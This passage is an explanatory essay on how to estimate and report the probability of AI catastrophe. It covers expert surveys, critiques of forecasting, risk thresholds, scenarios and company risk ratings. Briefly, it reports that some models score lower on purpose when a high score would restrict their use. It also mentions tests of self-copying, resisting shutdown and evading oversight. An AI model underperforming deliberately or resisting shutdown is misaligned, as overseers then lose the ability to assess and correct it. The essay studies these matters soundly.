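The plane comparison comes from a 2023 New York Times article by Yuval Noah Harari and his co-authors, who asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Correcting the survey's wording does little to weaken the comparison, because the comparison doesn't use that wording.

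Extinction estimates are also harder to check than footprint estimates. Google's researchers could correct the "five cars" figure because they could look up how large the models in the search had been. The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* explains why past deaths can't be used to check extinction estimates in the same way. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe current systems, not the future ones that people fear. AI companies have some relevant evidence, such as tests of whether models evade monitoring, and publishing it would narrow the dispute but not end it.

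People who disagree about catastrophe often have different models of how the future will unfold, whereas people who disagreed about the energy in a query mostly shared a formula and argued about the inputs. Field asked AI experts to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3, although the sample included only about ten safety researchers. Averaging the probabilities of two such groups can produce a number that neither believes. For example, if one group says 0.1% and the other 20%, the average is about 10%.

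Unlike an estimate of how much water past queries used, a forecast of catastrophe can change how likely that catastrophe is. If a 10% estimate leads governments to impose safeguards and no disaster follows, the estimate may still have been right when the forecaster made it. A forecast could also raise the risk, for example by convincing a government that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing to develop.

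### The case against using the numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue against using these forecasts in public policy in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept the forecasts as academic work and as a possible help to private decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government can't legitimately limit people's freedom without giving them a reason, and that a number alone is not a reason. If officials cited a 10% risk of catastrophe to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, those who lost out could fairly ask where the 10% came from. A forecaster might defend the figure with past cases, a theory or a good forecasting record, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject all three.

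Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and using a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it.

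Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk of an asteroid catastrophe. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate how often large ones occur. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.

Forecasters have no past cases or theory to work from, so they rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The top of that range was at least 100 times the bottom of the equivalent range for superforecasters, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

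They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show whom to trust, because errors about rare events barely affect scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

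That result depends on the mix of questions. A test of only very rare events would expose the second forecaster much sooner. If she gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, that outcome would have had about a 5% chance by her own figures. The harder problem is that skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so it is safer to report the high end of a vague estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons estimates could be too low, but set them aside because the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

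Their last premise is that a number, once accepted, can justify drastic measures. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which makes most downsides look small. They compare the extreme form of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

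### Can a government avoid the number?

Defenders of forecasting reply that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety policy costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The policy is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is higher than:

$10 billion ÷ ($100 trillion × 0.5) = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

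A government that rejects the policy is acting as if the risk were below the threshold, or as if the policy wouldn't work. The calculation narrows the question to whether the risk is above the threshold, without showing what the risk actually is. People with very different estimates may therefore give the same answer. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both above the threshold, while the 1 in 15 million that members of the public gave in one version of a survey is far below it.

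Leaving out numbers can also hide disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", a claim about probability with no figure for critics to dispute. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later found that his colleagues had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

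A series of probability estimates can show opinion changing even when the event has no close precedent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. But wars are common, so this success is weak evidence that a crowd could estimate the chance of extinction.

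Another reply is that a small chance of a very large loss deserves attention. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a benevolent planner who weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk, and might give up the technology if the risk could not fall to zero. The choice to give it up reverses only if people's well-being can rise without limit as they get richer, because enough wealth could then make up for the risk of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay large sums for safety.

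The model shows what a reduction in risk would be worth, but not whether any available programme would achieve it. It also doesn't address the main objection, which is that a guess of 1% isn't good enough to act on. Both sides accept that an actual 1% risk would justify drastic measures.

A reader's comment below the Princeton essay points out that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no baseline in which people do nothing. Analysts can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody acts, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. But AI exists only if people build it, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making a product that works. People who give a p(doom) seldom specify how much of that effort they assume. Claims about the emissions that AI avoids are weak for the same reason when they include no estimate of what emissions would have been without it.

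The essay makes a good case against putting a single p(doom) into a cost-benefit calculation, but not for ignoring the estimates altogether. It advises officials to choose policies that suit a range of estimates, so they need a range to work from. Another commenter points out that the authors test policies only against a negligible risk. A government that doesn't know the probability should also ask whether its policies would be adequate if the risk were high.

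### What could replace a single figure?

A range shows readers how far apart the answers are, but a spread of opinion is not a margin of error. Epoch AI's range for a ChatGPT query was an estimate of a definite amount of energy, whereas the range from 0.25% to 12% shows only what the middle half of one group believed. Readers learn more if the writer also explains why the answers differ. In the institute's follow-up project, one reason was that participants disagreed about how fast AI would change the world.

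Even a range reported with the factors behind it can obscure what people agree on. In Field's survey of experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. An article that divided the experts into believers and sceptics would miss this group.

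A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a stated assumption holds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes a pilot study of how fast AI might advance. Participants estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects.

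Readers can use such a pair of numbers to see which development to watch. They can also check whether the estimates are consistent, since someone who holds both can give the condition a probability of at most 44% (8 divided by 18). But people can easily quote the 18% without the "if".

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But a question precise enough to settle may be narrower than its title implies. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The detailed criteria defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% estimate but thought it meant little for policy.

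Scenarios can describe an uncertain future without assigning probabilities. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed four for the international report, in which AI progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel, from airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960, to DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but don't say how likely each one is. The scenarios help governments prepare for several futures, but readers may assume the four are equally likely. Rapid progress in 2026 has made the first scenario harder to defend, but the report gave no probability for it that could now be revised.

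Tests for warning signs are the closest thing to a direct measurement of catastrophic risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers research on abilities that could precede a loss of control, such as a model copying itself to other computers, resisting shutdown or improving the software it runs in. Researchers can repeat the same tests for these abilities on each new model. In 2025 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, two models did well at obtaining computing power, one of the steps towards copying themselves, but were less consistent at other steps.

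A low score on such tests is only weak reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now often recognise when they are being tested, and that some score lower when told that a high score would restrict their use. Researchers also haven't agreed on what score should trigger action. An ability is dangerous only if a model tends to use it harmfully and has the access to do so.

Documents without a headline number can still contain memorable phrases. The Singapore document reports fears that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". This comparison is as easy to repeat as "five cars", but it has no figure or method that a critic could correct.

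### How do official reports express the risk?

Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control. They write that some experts consider it implausible while others think it could lead to human extinction, and that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities it would require. They had access to numerical estimates of extinction risk, because the Forecasting Research Institute, which they cite for other forecasts, has published some. Without a percentage, journalists have no misleading figure to quote, but readers can't tell whether "some experts" means 5% of them or 50%.

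Leaving out numbers doesn't prevent alarming headlines either. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) released a scientific panel's preliminary report, which warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*, Shein (2026) wrote that the report concluded that nobody can currently guarantee that AI won't cause such harm. That statement and the headline are both true whether the risk is one in a million or one in two.

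Anthropic rates the risk from its own models in words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's overall rating in February 2026 was "very low but not negligible". In August the company raised its rating for misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with people's intentions, to "low" in high-stakes situations. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

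These ratings show which way the company's judgement moved, but not how far. The step from "very low" to "low" could mean a doubling of the risk or a hundredfold increase. Anthropic could avoid this problem by defining each term as a range of probabilities, as the UN's climate panel does, and printing the range beside the term.

The August report divides the expected harm from misalignment into factors to be multiplied, much as Joseph Carlsmith did with his six steps. But it rates them in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", so they can't be multiplied. Much of its case depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities to evade oversight. If that claim is wrong, the lack of observed misbehaviour is much weaker evidence of safety.

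Outside reviews can show how well the evidence supports a rating. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research as very low. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and found that it did not adequately support the rating, although METR agreed with the rating based on other evidence. A journalist who reported only the rating or only the criticism would mislead readers.

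A one-word rating can also draw attention away from facts that are easier to understand. Most coverage of the August report led with the change to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That article led instead with the 133 million chats, which took place over eleven months.

### Six rules and what they cost

The outcome, the deadline and any conditions belong in the same sentence as the figure. Evan Hubinger's 10% and Dario Amodei's 25% were for different outcomes, yet an article can list both as if they measured the same risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* distinguishes between catastrophes, from which people can eventually recover, and existential catastrophes, after which humanity never regains its full potential. Including these details makes sentences longer. It is especially awkward when the original question set no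 deadline, because the writer must then say so.

Readers also need to know who answered and in what format. Median estimates differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on whether people answered with a percentage or as "1 in X". Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected in Scientific American that the AI Impacts survey's sample left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Because these details can sound like an attempt to discredit the respondents, writers should give them for low estimates as well as high ones.

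Reporting the range guards against what happened to Epoch AI's estimate, which others repeated without its range. A narrow range probably reduces readers' trust only slightly. A range as wide as "0.25% to 12%" may seem useless to them, but a single figure would hide how little anyone knows about the probability of extinction.

An estimate from a survey should be reported with the date when people gave their answers, which may be years before the article. Google's 2009 figure for the energy used by a search still appears in comparisons with current chatbots, and opinions about AI can go out of date faster. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they published an early update to their first report because a single annual one could not keep up. An old date can make an article look stale, and an editor may prefer to drop the figure.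 If nobody has repeated the survey, it is still better to date the old figure than to leave the date out.

Each sentence should stay true when quoted alone. The abstract of Google's paper and the Washington Post's bottle graphic both lacked caveats that appeared further down. Writers can test a sentence by pasting it into an empty document and reading it as a stranger would. Sentences that pass tend to be cumbersome, and an article full of them is repetitive. People can also still quote only half of a sentence.

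A correction should appear where the original claim did and be just as prominent, which did not happen with "five cars". METR (2026) followed a better practice when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and listed the differences between its two reviews. A publisher that does this must track its old claims and admit mistakes that many readers never noticed.

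An outlet that reports probabilities should also distinguish corrections from updates. If it misreported a survey, it should correct the error. If the forecasters have since changed their minds, the old figure was accurate for its date, and the outlet should add the new one without calling the old one an error.

### Rewriting one headline

"Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" breaks most of these rules in ten words. A version in one sentence, using the larger 2023 survey, could read:

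In an October 2023 survey, 661 machine-learning researchers answered a question about the chance that people will fail to control advanced AI and, as a result, die out or permanently lose power over their future. About half of them put the chance at 10% or more.

This is accurate when quoted alone, but it is more than four times as long. It leaves out the low response rate, the missing deadline and the lower answers to a similar question. Three sentences have room for these:

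An October 2023 survey asked some machine-learning researchers how likely people are to fail to control advanced AI and, as a result, die out or permanently lose power over their future. About half of the 661 who answered put the chance at 10% or more. Another 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI advances of any kind would cause either outcome, and at least half of them put it at 5% or less. Only 15% of those invited took part in the survey, the questions set no deadline, and nobody can check the answers against past cases.

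The longer version still omits the superforecasters, whose median estimate for extinction by 2100 was far lower. Its second sentence is also unclear when quoted alone, because "the same outcome" is defined in the sentence before. Repeating the definition would fix that, but few editors would accept the same long phrase in consecutive sentences.

Neither version fits in a headline of about a dozen words, so the best choice is to drop the percentage, as in "Many AI researchers see some risk of AI catastrophe, 2023 survey finds". Readers don't learn how large the researchers thought the risk was, but the survey supports this claim better than it supports any particular percentage.
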